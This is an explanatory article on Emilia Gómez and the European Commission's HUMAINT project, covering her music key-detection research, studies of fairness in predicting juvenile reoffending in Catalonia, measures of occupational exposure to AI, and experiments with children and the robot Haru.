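# Emilia Gómez and the HUMAINT project on AI and human behaviour

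## How did a music researcher come to lead HUMAINT, and what was it meant to study?

Emilia Gómez is a Spanish engineer and computer scientist who leads HUMAINT (Human Behaviour and Machine Intelligence), a European Commission team that studies how artificial intelligence affects people. The team works in Seville at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, which supplies evidence for EU policy. Before joining the JRC in January 2018, Gómez spent nearly twenty years on music information retrieval (MIR), the field that builds algorithms to describe, search and recommend music. HUMAINT started as a three-year research project, but the Commission's Knowledge4Policy page *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, last updated in March 2026, describes it as a well-established team that also contributes to EU policy on AI.

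### A career between engineering and music

Gómez studied telecommunication engineering at the University of Seville and piano performance at the city's conservatoire. *Emilia Gómez Gutiérrez*, a profile by ICREA, the Catalan institution that awarded her a research fellowship in 2015, dates the engineering degree to 1999. A year later she completed a postgraduate diploma in acoustics, signal processing and computer science applied to music at IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris. She then moved to Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona and finished a doctorate in computer science in 2006. Her website lists its topic as "Tonal Description of Music Audio Signals".

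She stayed in Barcelona after her doctorate and taught at the Higher School of Music of Catalonia. She then joined the university's Music Technology Group, became an associate professor in 2011 and led the group's Music Information Research Lab. She also made research visits to Stockholm, Montreal and London, and co-founded BMAT, a company that grew out of the group. In a 2018 interview with Cynthia Liem and Jochen Huber for SIGMM Records, a newsletter for multimedia researchers, Gómez said one drawback of working across fields was that engineers took her for a musician and musicians took her for an engineer.

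### How software finds the key of a piece

Her work on musical keys is a good example of what the field does. In Western music, a key consists of a home note, called the tonic, and a mode, either major or minor. There are twelve possible tonics, so there are 24 keys. Listeners notice when the key changes and tend to hear some similarity between pieces in the same key, so software that identifies keys can help people search and sort a large music collection. Identifying the key of a recording is difficult because the software has to work from a sound wave that mixes all the instruments together, without a list of notes.

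The way in is the pitch class. Doubling a frequency raises a note by an octave, and musicians give both notes the same name: 440 Hz and 880 Hz are both A. If A counts as class 0 and each semitone adds one, the class *p* of a frequency *f* is

*p* = round(12 × log₂(*f* / 440)) mod 12

For 440 Hz the logarithm is 0, so *p* is 0. For 880 Hz the logarithm is 1, so *p* is 12 mod 12, which is also 0. 660 Hz gives 7.02, which rounds to 7, the class of E.

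In 1999 Takuya Fujishima used a profile of pitch classes to recognise chords. Gómez developed it into the harmonic pitch class profile, and in 2004 Gómez and Herrera's *Estimating the Tonality of Polyphonic Audio Files* tested how well it could find the key of classical recordings. Their software cuts a recording into frames, picks out the strongest frequencies in each, and assigns each frequency to a pitch class, using steps finer than a semitone and a weighting that allows for differences in tuning. It then rescales each frame to remove differences in loudness and averages the frames into a single profile of how strongly each pitch class sounds in the excerpt.

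To turn the profile into a key, the software needs a template for each key. Gómez and Herrera based theirs on a 1982 psychology experiment in which Krumhansl and Kessler played experienced musicians a few chords to establish a key and then had them rate how well each of the twelve notes fitted. Those ratings described single notes, so Gómez and Herrera adapted them by giving each note weight from the main chords that contain it. In C major, for example, G gets weight from both the C chord (C, E, G) and the G chord (G, B, D). They also allowed for overtones. An A played at 220 Hz also sounds at 440, 660, 880 and 1,100 Hz, which puts some energy into E and C sharp. One major and one minor template are enough for all 24 keys, because B major has the same shape as A major shifted up by two semitones. The software correlates the profile with all 24 versions and picks the key with the highest correlation.

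Gómez and Herrera collected 878 excerpts and held back 217 for testing. They compared the template method with standard machine learning programs trained on the other 661, and with a combination of the two.

| Share of test excerpts correct | Template from listeners' ratings | Best machine learning program | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key (tonic and mode) | 59% | 63% | 64% |
| Mode only | 82% | 84% | 83% |
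| Tonic only | 65% | 72% | 77% |

A random guess among 24 keys would be right about 4% of the time. Many of the template method's mistakes were musically close. Of all its mistakes, 19% confused a major key with the minor key that shares its notes, another 19% landed on the key a fifth below, and 24% were tuning errors of a semitone. The labels were rough because they came from an online CD database that nobody had checked systematically. The method also assumed that an excerpt stays in one key, and it ignored the order of the notes. Even so, a model built on listeners' judgements came within four points of the best trained program on the full task, a gap of eight or nine excerpts in the test set. Gómez and Herrera found this puzzling and called for further experiments.

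In a journal article, *Tonal Description of Polyphonic Audio for Music Content Processing*, Gómez also proposed using the same profile to measure how similar two excerpts are in their harmony, which search and recommendation programs need to do. *A Multidimensional Model for Quantifying Tonal Strength* (2026) counts the harmonic pitch class profile among the representations still widely used to find keys in audio, because a change of instrument affects it relatively little. Newer systems learn their own representations from the sound. For written melodies, *Computational Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis* (2026) still uses the older procedure of correlating a piece with 24 key profiles.

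### Concerts, archives and the international society

Two European projects used this kind of analysis outside the laboratory. From 2013 to 2016, PHENICX applied it to symphonic concerts. Liem, a computer scientist and pianist at Delft University of Technology, initiated the project, with the Royal Concertgebouw Orchestra as a partner. In an interview with Bennie Mols (2022), *A scientist’s opinion*, Gómez described the project's app for Beethoven's third symphony, the *Eroica*. Concertgoers could use it before, during and after the performance to find patterns in the music or hear how different instruments play a theme. The aim was to make complex music accessible to people who did not know it well.

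TROMPA, a later project, built and enriched archives of public-domain music by combining human work with AI. Its researchers made web applications for choir singers, orchestras, musicologists, pianists and music enthusiasts, so that each group could use the archive and add to it. According to a biography on the conference site Underline, Gómez coordinated TROMPA from UPF while she was leading HUMAINT, so she continued to work on music. She told Mols that music is more than data, since culture and emotion lie partly outside the recording and are very hard for a machine to take into account.

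By then she had begun to ask who builds such systems and whom they serve. She told Liem and Huber that many researchers in her field wanted algorithms to lead listeners to music outside the mainstream, and through it to other cultures and ideas. In a 2016 blog post, two years before HUMAINT, she was already asking how algorithms affect people. She cited a study of her field's main conference, in which women made up 14.7% of authors. She argued that a mostly male profession builds unbalanced design decisions into music software without noticing, and she wondered whether that was why such technology appealed less to women. She offered this as a conjecture, and the authorship figures alone cannot prove it.

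The conference belongs to the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), and Gómez was its first female president. The society's own documents indicate that she served from January 2018 to December 2019, although her website lists 2017 to 2019 and the biography printed with the SIGMM interview also has her taking office in 2017. In early 2016 Gómez announced that she had become president-elect on 1 January and would take over in two years, and Gómez (2023), in *Personal reflection on my ISMIR journey*, also gives 2018 as the start. ISMIR's *2018 business meeting* (2018) lists her as president of a board serving until 31 December 2019. That month, AudioLabs Erlangen's *ISMIR Presidency* (2019) announced the election of Meinard Müller, who had been president-elect under her. The 2017 date probably comes from her second year as president-elect.

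### A three-year project in Seville

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) set up its Centre for Advanced Studies (CAS) in 2016 to bring in outside researchers to work on new subjects that its routine policy support might miss. According to a JRC brochure, a senior scientist who is well established in the field leads each project, often with postdoctoral researchers. Projects last at most three years, after which the JRC may take them into its core work. By the end of 2019 the centre had started five projects, on subjects that included migration and economic forecasting, and the JRC had absorbed one of them.

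HUMAINT was among the five. Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) announced it in November 2017, in *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*, as a three-year interdisciplinary project on how machine learning might affect human behaviour and the welfare of society. The project belonged to the JRC and ran at its Seville site, in the city where Gómez had trained, although the newspaper *ABC* had reported that the Commission was commissioning a study from UPF. The team did not exist yet, and the announcement included an open call for postdoctoral researchers. On 9 November Gómez introduced the project at a public debate in Barcelona, where Vladimir Estivill spoke about robots that make ethical decisions, Carlos Castillo about bias in machine learning, and Xavier Serra about cultural bias in computer models of music.

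Gómez was known for her work on music, but HUMAINT covered much more than that. The most likely link is the kind of research she had done. ICREA described it as trying to understand how humans describe music and to reproduce those descriptions with computational models, including models that sort music by emotion or culture. The JRC justified its new line of work in similar terms. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC*, a report by Anderberg, Asturiol and colleagues on the JRC's first internal AI workshop in May 2018, observed that AI techniques had begun to model abstract human concepts "such as emotion or culture", and that their practical use raised the question of how they affect behaviour. Gómez has since described her own path in the same way, as a move from music to the wider effects of algorithms that learn from data.

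Gómez took up the post in January 2018, on leave from her professorship. In September, Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Interview to Emilia Gómez* (2018) still listed her as head of the music lab. The HUMAINT entry in the May workshop report names Marius Miron, Songül Tolan, Vicky Charisi and Bertin Martens alongside her. The JRC states at the front of such reports that its scientific output does not imply a policy position of the Commission, and the same is true of everything HUMAINT has published.

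### The workshop of March 2018

The project opened with a workshop at Universitat Pompeu Fabra on 5 and 6 March 2018. According to the university's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, participants were to draw up a research roadmap with a short review of the state of the art, a list of open challenges and some agreement on practical ways to tackle them. Gómez also wanted a community of outside researchers for the project to work with, and the JRC wanted to find collaborators.

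Guests from her own department included Castillo (social computing), Gustavo Deco and Rubén Moreno (computational neuroscience), Anders Jonsson (artificial intelligence), Miguel Ángel González Ballester (medical technology), Sergi Jordà (human-computer interaction), and Perfecto Herrera, her co-author on the key-finding study. Former students and staff came from industry: Joan Serrà from the telecoms company Telefónica, Fabien Girardin from the data branch of the bank BBVA, and Fabien Gouyon from the online radio service Pandora. Gómez told Liem and Huber that philosophy, law and psychology were represented too. She found communication the hardest part of working in such diverse teams, and suggested they might need shared glossaries.

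HUMAINT began just as EU institutions were looking for evidence on the questions it meant to study. UnBias, a British research project on fairness in algorithms, took part and published an account a few days later, UnBias' *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (2018). The Commission had promised a comprehensive European approach to AI and robotics for the first half of that year. On 7 March, a working group of the Greens in the European Parliament heard experts on AI and ethics. On 9 March, the Commission's ethics advisers called for a common legal and ethical framework for AI, and the Commission invited applications for a high-level expert group on the subject.

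*Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (Gómez, Castillo and colleagues, 2018), a working paper with 26 authors, reported the workshop's results the same year. Nine of the co-authors were members or alumni of Gómez's department, so the first agenda drew a good deal on people she already knew. Each expert contributed a short position statement and named challenges for research, and the paper closes with a list of emerging topics and strategies. The challenges concern human and machine intelligence, the possible effects of algorithms on people's cognitive abilities and decisions, and the need to evaluate and regulate such systems. The paper reports expert opinion and discussion rather than experiments, and it was useful to the project for choosing research questions.

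### Goals, working principles and scenarios

In March 2018, UnBias recorded three goals for HUMAINT: to provide a scientific understanding of machine versus human intelligence, to analyse how algorithms influence human capabilities and decision making, and to identify challenges that policy makers would need to address. By the internal workshop in May, the second goal covered "cognitive and socio-emotional development" alongside decision making, which made room for research on children. The third goal was now to give policy makers insights on the other two, a more active role than identifying challenges for them.

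The team also committed to making its research interdisciplinary, reproducible and collaborative, as *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021) later explained. It would combine behavioural studies with machine learning and statistics, publish its papers, datasets, code and research protocols openly, and work with other research institutions. Little of this was new to Gómez. As president of ISMIR, she had listed reproducibility and openness among the society's values, and her earlier work had combined psychology with signal processing.

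An annual school in Seville extended the network. The Joint Research Centre's call for the first one, *HUMAINT Winter school on AI* (2018), offered doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers lectures and tutored projects. Topics included machine learning, robotics, discrimination, the future of work and certification.

Human behaviour is too large a subject for a small team to study whole, so HUMAINT picked four areas of life, which it called scenarios, where AI might have a strong social impact. It planned to look for what they had in common. The scenario on music and culture directly continued Gómez's earlier research. It covered the recommendation of recorded music from large commercial catalogues and the partly automatic creation of new music. Gómez had mostly studied how well a program could describe or find music, while HUMAINT studied how such programs change people's relationship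 with music and culture.

The other three scenarios fell outside the research interests that ICREA listed for Gómez before the move, all of which concerned music. In criminal justice, the team set out to compare human and algorithmic decisions for signs of discrimination, and to design algorithms for fairness as well as accuracy. Its material included criminological assessments of defendants in Catalonia. Castillo, who had spoken on algorithmic bias at the November debate, brought expertise in this area that Gómez's record lacked.

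To study AI's effect on work, the researchers planned to break occupations down into tasks, and tasks into the cognitive abilities they require. They would then map the most active fields of AI research onto those abilities and estimate which occupations AI was most likely to transform. They intended to check the framework against three international databases on what people do in their jobs.

The last scenario concerned children and social robots, which are designed to interact with people through speech, gaze or gesture. The team planned to study children at school and at play, using existing robots with behaviours designed for these studies. In the first year, the team studied how children solve a problem when they can choose whether to interact with a robot. In the second, it planned to examine how a robot's earlier cognitive and social behaviour affects a child's trust in it. After that,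 it hoped to test how robots could contribute when children think creatively together.

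## What did the project find about algorithms in justice and AI at work?

In criminal justice, HUMAINT asked whether a program could predict reoffending better than trained staff, and whether it would treat different groups of young people alike. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019), Songül Tolan and Marius Miron of the HUMAINT team, with Gómez and Carlos Castillo, compared machine learning with a risk assessment that professionals already used in Catalonia. The study won the best paper award at the International Conference on AI and Law, according to *Machine Learning may lead to unfairness*, a post on Miron's blog.

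### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

A research centre in the Catalan justice department supplied records on 4,753 people who had offended between the ages of 12 and 17 and finished a juvenile sentence in 2010. The records show whether they had reoffended by the end of 2015. For 855 of them, staff had also completed the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY), a questionnaire that guides a professional through factors that raise or lower the risk of violence. Staff completed it towards the end of the sentence, so the result did not influence the sentence.

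SAVRY has 24 risk factors, covering a young person's history, character and social surroundings. The professional rates each one low, moderate or high, using criteria in the manual. For past violence, for example, no violent acts count as low, one or two as moderate, and three or more as high. The professional also marks six protective factors, such as a strong interest in school or work, as present or absent. The risk ratings add up to a total score, but the professional uses their own judgement to decide whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. Tolan and colleagues tested both the total score and this final judgement.

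The researchers compared these with seven standard kinds of machine learning model, from logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, to a small neural network. The models used only SAVRY items, only demographic data and criminal history, or all of these together. The researchers scored every method on the same 855 people, always on cases left out of the model's training, and repeated the procedure 50 times with different random splits.

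They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The SAVRY total reached 0.64, the professionals' verdict 0.66, and the best model with all the inputs 0.71. With SAVRY items alone, the best models only matched the professionals at 0.66, while demographics and criminal history alone gave 0.70. Almost all of the gain therefore came from facts such as age, sex, nationality and past offences. The comparison was slightly uneven, because SAVRY estimates the risk of violence and the study counted reoffending in general.

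To check group fairness, meaning that a tool's errors or outcomes are similar across groups, the researchers compared three rates:

- the share of each group that a method flags as high risk;
- the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags;
- the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it misses.

They divided each group's rate by that of a reference group and treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. That range comes from US law and has no legal force in Catalonia.

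The models did worse than SAVRY on these tests. Among people who did not reoffend, they wrongly flagged foreigners almost twice as often as Spanish nationals. Among those who did reoffend, they missed a smaller share of foreigners than of Spanish nationals. Men fared worse than women. *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with the same data, found that logistic regression wrongly flagged men three or four times as often as women when its inputs included demographics and criminal history.

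SAVRY's total score stayed mostly within the acceptable range, so Tolan and colleagues called it fair in general. The main exception was young people from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. Both the total score and the professionals' verdict put them at a disadvantage, though the models trained on demographics and criminal history did so more strongly. Foreigners as a whole averaged only about one point more than Spaniards on the SAVRY total, which runs to 48. The models learned much larger differences from the other data.

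### Why different reoffending rates lead to unequal errors

Part of the explanation is that the groups reoffended at different rates. In the sample, 40% of men and 20% of women reoffended, as did 32% of Spaniards and 46% of foreigners. Among foreigners, the rate was 45% for Latin Americans and 55% for people from the Maghreb. With differences this large, a tool that finds reoffenders equally well in two groups, and whose warnings are equally reliable in both, will still wrongly flag a larger share of the people who don't reoffend in one of them.

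In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each, with 40 reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| Invented example | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 40 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool catches | 24 | 12 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 40 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 16 of 60 (27%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

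In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend, then

false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

When *c* and *v* are the same in both groups, only *p* can make the rates differ, and a higher *p* always means more false alarms. To bring the first group's rate down to 10%, the tool could wrongly flag only 6 of that group's 60 non-reoffenders. If it still caught 24 reoffenders, 80% of its warnings in that group would be right, compared with 60% in the second, so the same warning would imply a different chance of reoffending in each group. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no tool can make several such measures equal across groups when reoffending rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly.

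The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that the tool had a disparate impact on black defendants. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that the debate paid too little attention to patterns of unfairness in the data behind the tool. Statistical tests can detect differences in errors between groups but cannot determine which of them are unjust.

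### Looking for the causes

Miron and colleagues then tried to separate two possible causes of the bias, the unequal reoffending rates and inputs that reveal a person's sex or nationality. To test the first, they added cases to the training data until the rates matched. To test the second, they used an existing method that removes information about group membership from the data, including what other inputs reveal indirectly.

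Matching the rates and removing group information both narrowed the gaps when the models used demographics and criminal history, so both causes seem to matter. Unequal rates cannot be the whole explanation, because matching them did little when the models used only SAVRY items. Matching the rates lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on average, while removing group information lowered it by about 0.06.

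Some of the improvement in fairness came from making more mistakes about the group that had been better off. When the models used all the inputs, removing information about nationality raised the share of Spanish non-reoffenders who were wrongly flagged, without lowering it for foreigners. In some tests, correcting the difference between the sexes went too far, and the models began to disadvantage women. Matching the rates for foreigners as a whole left people from the Maghreb worse off than Spaniards. Deleting nationality from the inputs would not have solved this, because models that used only SAVRY items, which don't include nationality, still disadvantaged people from the Maghreb.

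Miron and colleagues were also concerned that sex, nationality, age and criminal record, none of which a young person can change, were among the models' most important inputs. SAVRY includes things that treatment can change, such as drug use or trouble with peers. The researchers argued that a justice system that relied only on fixed traits could be "coercive, rather than transforming".

The 855 people in the data do not represent all young offenders, because staff tended to use SAVRY on people with a higher risk of violence. Only 108 were women, and about 22 of those reoffended, so a few cases could change the results for women considerably. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), which reused the Catalan records for 4,652 people, found that uncertainty in small groups made it nearly impossible to say reliably whether a model was fair.

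Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its members will appear as reoffenders, while people who reoffend without getting caught will count as not having reoffended. The higher rates for foreigners may therefore partly reflect policing, and a model trained on the records would learn the effects of that policing too.

Miron and colleagues knew of no machine learning system in use for predicting juvenile reoffending at the time, so the studies were a warning about a plausible future use. They thought the gains in accuracy were worth having, but only with human oversight. Gómez and Castillo likewise said in Biotech Spain's *Can algorithms effectively predict if a young person will reoffend* that people should use algorithms critically and together with justice experts.

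### From jobs to AI benchmarks

In its research on work, the project studied which occupations AI was most likely to affect. Economists and AI researchers, again including Gómez, wrote *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021). The things people do at work rarely resemble the tasks on which researchers test AI, so the team used cognitive abilities to connect the two. Few jobs involve playing Go, for example, but a program that plays it well needs memory, learning and planning, which many jobs also need.

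The team started with 119 occupations and broke them down into 59 tasks, such as lifting people, reading emails or negotiating. They used three sources to measure how much each occupation involves each task: the European Working Conditions Survey, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), and O\*NET, a US database of occupations. In the surveys, workers report how often they do something, while O\*NET rates how much a job requires it. The team converted all the answers and ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. To use O\*NET, they assumed that an occupation involves much the same tasks in Europe as in the United States.

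Next, they linked the tasks to 14 abilities. Some abilities, such as communication and emotional control, deal with people. Others deal with ideas, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, or with things, such as vision and navigation. Seven researchers from sociology, psychology, computer science and economics made the links by hand, with six of them judging each task. They worked separately, discussed the results and then judged the tasks again. An ability counted if at least two of the six considered it absolutely necessary for the task. For instance, they linked writing an email to comprehension and communication, and standing to none of the abilities.

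AI specialists then linked the same abilities to 328 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so the team weighted each benchmark by research activity, measured by how often it appeared in AI Topics, an archive of news and papers about AI. This shows how much attention a problem gets, which may not lead to progress. The counts also look noisy. Go scored six times as high as ImageNet, a famous image recognition benchmark, and DRIVE, a small collection of retinal images, also scored higher than ImageNet. The search may have picked up ordinary uses of the words "go" and "drive".

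In the last step, the team calculated each ability's share of an occupation's total ability needs. They multiplied that share by the ability's share of AI research, then added up the results for each occupation.

A toy calculation with invented numbers and only two abilities shows the principle. An office job involves reading at an intensity of 0.9 and lifting at 0.3. Reading needs comprehension and lifting needs physical coordination, so the job is 75% comprehension (0.9 out of 1.2) and 25% coordination. A cleaning job has 0.2 for reading and 0.6 for lifting, which gives 25% and 75%. Suppose that 70% of AI research concerns comprehension and 30% coordination:

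- office job: 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60
- cleaning job: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

The office job is more exposed. If research shifted to 40% comprehension and 60% coordination, the scores would become 0.45 and 0.55, and the order would reverse. The real calculation also averages similar tasks first, so that an activity does not gain weight just because more survey questions cover it.

### The 2021 ranking

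Electrotechnology engineers were the most exposed to AI, followed by database and network professionals, software developers, other engineers, and mathematicians and statisticians. General office clerks were at the 80th percentile of exposure and medical doctors at the 71st. Street vendors, vehicle and window cleaners, kitchen assistants, domestic cleaners and waiters were the least exposed. Most of the exposure came through abilities that deal with ideas. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas earlier computerisation had mainly affected jobs with mid-level pay.

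Some occupations' positions in the ranking depended heavily on how the researchers linked tasks to abilities. When the team made the links somewhat stricter or looser, train drivers moved from the 72nd percentile to the 97th or the 25th, and hotel and restaurant managers from the 12th to the 8th or the 62nd. Engineers and cleaners hardly moved. The ranking also agreed only weakly with three other indices of the time, with correlations of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.46. The ranking is more convincing at the two ends of the scale than in the middle.

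A high exposure score means that AI research concentrates on abilities the job uses. Tolan and colleagues stressed that it does not mean the job will be automated. Whether an employer cuts jobs depends on what the technology costs compared with wages, how the firm reorganises its work, and demand. If AI helps an accountant finish in half the time, the firm might need fewer accountants, or it might lower its prices and win more clients. The researchers thought that in many cases AI was more likely to assist workers than to replace them, but they could not test this with their scores. The effect on inequality was also uncertain, because AI could narrow income gaps by replacing highly paid workers or widen them by making those workers more productive.

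The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because it used research activity from 2018, before chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 2018 data included almost no research on social interaction or on machines judging their own limits.

### How newer studies measure exposure

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft studied how people actually use AI by analysing 200,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to the work activities it involved, such as gathering information or explaining something to others. An occupation scored high if people often used Copilot for its activities, and if Copilot usually completed the request and could handle a good part of the activity.

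Computing, office support and sales occupations scored high. The first two fit the 2021 ranking well, but sales fits only partly, because that ranking put sales and marketing professionals at the 82nd percentile and shop salespersons at the 9th. The link with pay nearly disappeared, with a correlation of 0.13. *Inteligencia artificial y empleo en España* (2025) has since applied the Microsoft scores to jobs in Spain.

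Tomlinson and colleagues also compared their scores with a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which in 2023 used the language model GPT-4 to judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes. The correlation was 0.73, so predicted and actual use largely agreed. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) rated tasks by whether AI could do them and compared the ratings with recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The correlation was lower, at 0.60 across all occupations and 0.48 among cognitive ones.

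*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) points out that usage data also miss some uses of AI. For example, Claude's records will not show lawyers' use of a specialised legal product. Anthropic's measure also counts a task only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and GPT-4 had rated it as feasible in 2023, so the measure is partly based on the predictions that researchers use it to check. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to this measure scored above zero, but a zero does not prove that nobody uses AI for the task.

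Mouchel and colleagues built their own index by having seven AI models rate almost 19,000 combinations of occupation and task. The results depended most on how much credit they gave a task that AI could speed up only with extra software. With half credit, the version adjusted to Claude usage gave a lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 study, and with no credit it gave a higher one. No data can settle how much credit is right. Adjusting the scores to Claude usage also shifted exposure towards better-paid jobs, so the link between exposure and pay still depends on the method. Tolan and colleagues reported such a link, but Microsoft's data hardly showed one. Like the HUMAINT team, Mouchel and colleagues insist that exposure does not mean job loss or predict wages.

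*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) cites the 2021 framework and likewise examines which cognitive abilities a task needs and whether AI has them.

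## What did it find about children with robots and people listening to music?

HUMAINT's experiments with children began with the question of when a robot should help. Vicky Charisi led them, with Gómez as a co-author. *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction* (Charisi, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) compared a robot that offered help at every turn with one that waited for the child to ask. The paper's contribution statement credits Charisi with the idea and the design, and Gómez with helping to carry out the study, analyse the data and write the paper.

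### Solving a puzzle with a robot

Twenty children aged 6 to 11 worked on the Tower of Hanoi at a summer camp in a Spanish primary school. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *d* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*d* − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and five need 31. Psychologists use the puzzle to study planning, because a child sometimes has to resist a move that looks like progress and make one that seems to lead away from the goal.

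The robot was Haru, a small tabletop machine from the Honda Research Institute in Japan. It used lights to show which disk to move and to which peg, and did not speak. A researcher operated it out of sight from a corner of the classroom, and the team had told the children this beforehand.

Each child had four sessions of 10 to 15 minutes within a week and worked without the robot in the first and the last. In the two middle sessions, ten children took turns with Haru, which gave feedback on their last move and suggested the next one. The other ten worked on their own and got a suggestion only when they asked for it, aloud or by pressing a button.

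To compare towers of different heights, the researchers divided the number of extra moves a child made by the minimum number needed. A three-disk tower takes at least 7 moves, so a child who took 14 would score 1, while a perfect solution scores 0. While the robot was present, the turn-taking group did better. Its average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 depending on the tower's height, compared with 0.45 to 1.18 for the group that could ask for help. This is to be expected because the robot suggested about every other move in the turn-taking group. In the last session, without the robot, the group that had been free to ask for help did better overall.

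| Disks (fewest moves) | Extra moves per necessary move, turn-taking group | Extra moves per necessary move, group that could ask |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (15) | no attempts | 0.60 (1 puzzle) |
| 5 (31) | 3.52 (2 puzzles) | 1.00 (2 puzzles) |
| 6 (63) | 1.78 (4 puzzles) | 2.55 (2 puzzles) |
| 7 (127) | 1.59 (5 puzzles) | 1.15 (4 puzzles) |

Averaged over all the puzzles in the table, the scores were about 2.0 and 1.4. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.24. The turn-taking group did better on six-disk towers. The children also chose when to move on to a taller tower, so the two groups did not solve the same set of puzzles. Six of the ten children who could ask for help had not completed the first session, so it is hard to rule out that this group was better at the puzzle from the start.

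Charisi and colleagues think the freedom to explore helped the children learn. Another possibility is practice, because children who worked on their own could make more moves than those who had to wait for the robot. A third group that got the same amount of help, but could not choose when, would have made it easier to tell these explanations apart.

Nine of the ten children who could ask for help did so at least once. Younger children tended to ask more often, even though they worked on shorter towers. Children working with four disks, whose average age was 6.8, asked about four times for every 15 necessary moves. Those working with six disks, whose average age was 8.3, asked about twice for every 63. A 10-year-old, the only child to solve seven disks in these sessions, never asked for help.

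The researchers also followed four children move by move. One of them, an eight-year-old they called Sophie, was in the turn-taking group. In the first session she solved the three-disk puzzle easily but went wrong with four disks, at a point where she had to move a disk away from the goal. With the robot, she solved the five-disk puzzle in the fewest possible moves. But when she tried five disks alone in the last session, she made the right choice at only four of the eight points that called for such a move.

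Charisi and colleagues kept the sample small so that they could watch each child closely, and they planned a larger study whose results would generalise. The children spent at most half an hour on the puzzle with the robot and took the final test within the same week. The results are a reason to test robots that wait for a child to ask, but they cannot show how such robots affect a child's development over months or years.

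*The Effects of Robot Cognitive Reliability and Social Positioning* (Charisi, Merino and colleagues, 2021) came close to the study of trust that the project had planned. The researchers built a version of Haru that worked without a human operator and tested it with pairs of children aged 5 to 8 solving a problem together. They wanted to know how the robot's behaviour changed how the group worked together, which is related to trust but broader. Gómez is the last of the paper's six authors.

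### The report on children's rights

In 2020, the JRC and the Honda Research Institute used Haru to try out UNICEF's draft guidance on AI for children. They worked with children and teachers in Uganda, Japan and Greece, partly because research on robots and children comes mostly from rich countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (Charisi, Chaudron and colleagues, 2022) describes this trial as an example of how children can take part in the design of AI. The report is part of a wider JRC activity on children's rights that is linked to HUMAINT, and Gómez is the last of its seven authors.

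The report reviews research on social robots, recommender systems and conversational agents such as chatbots and smart speakers. It cites the team's own experiments as evidence that social robots can support children's problem solving. The puzzle study is weak evidence for that, because both groups had a robot and it compared only two ways of helping. The report is more cautious about the field as a whole, noting that most experiments use simple tasks in controlled settings, that few last longer than several months, and that children may react to a robot partly because it is new to them.

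The JRC also consulted young people, researchers and officials. Ten young people from eight European countries joined an online workshop in April 2021, and eight Spanish teenagers contributed the results of two workshops of their own. The JRC's companion report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child: Young people's views and perspectives*, covers all 18. In November and December 2021, eight outside experts, eight JRC researchers and seven EU policymakers met for three more workshops.

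The young participants worried about how much personal data they had to give up to use an app, and one of them asked whether anyone could really refuse. They wanted online services to disclose when they use AI, much as websites do with cookies, and to explain it in language a child can understand. They also wanted designers to assess the risks to children before a product goes on sale.

The report starts from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child and groups children's rights under protection (such as privacy and safety), provision (such as education and play) and participation (such as a say in decisions that affect them). These rights can conflict. Software that keeps children safe online may need to collect a lot of data about them, while strict limits on AI to protect their privacy could make it harder for them to take part in public debate. Charisi and colleagues want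 policymakers to weigh all these rights, not only protection.

They set out five requirements for AI that children use:

- restraint, so that AI serves a valuable purpose and its environmental cost counts;
- transparency and accountability;
- inclusion and non-discrimination;
- privacy, data protection and safety;
- respect for children's agency.

The last of these includes the option not to use AI at all, with equal opportunities for children who choose other activities. The Joint Research Centre's *Examining artificial intelligence technologies through the lens of children's rights* (2022) also calls for long-term studies of how AI affects children's thinking, development and play. Its main recommendation is that researchers, policymakers and companies should involve children and their carers when they plan new policies and projects on AI.

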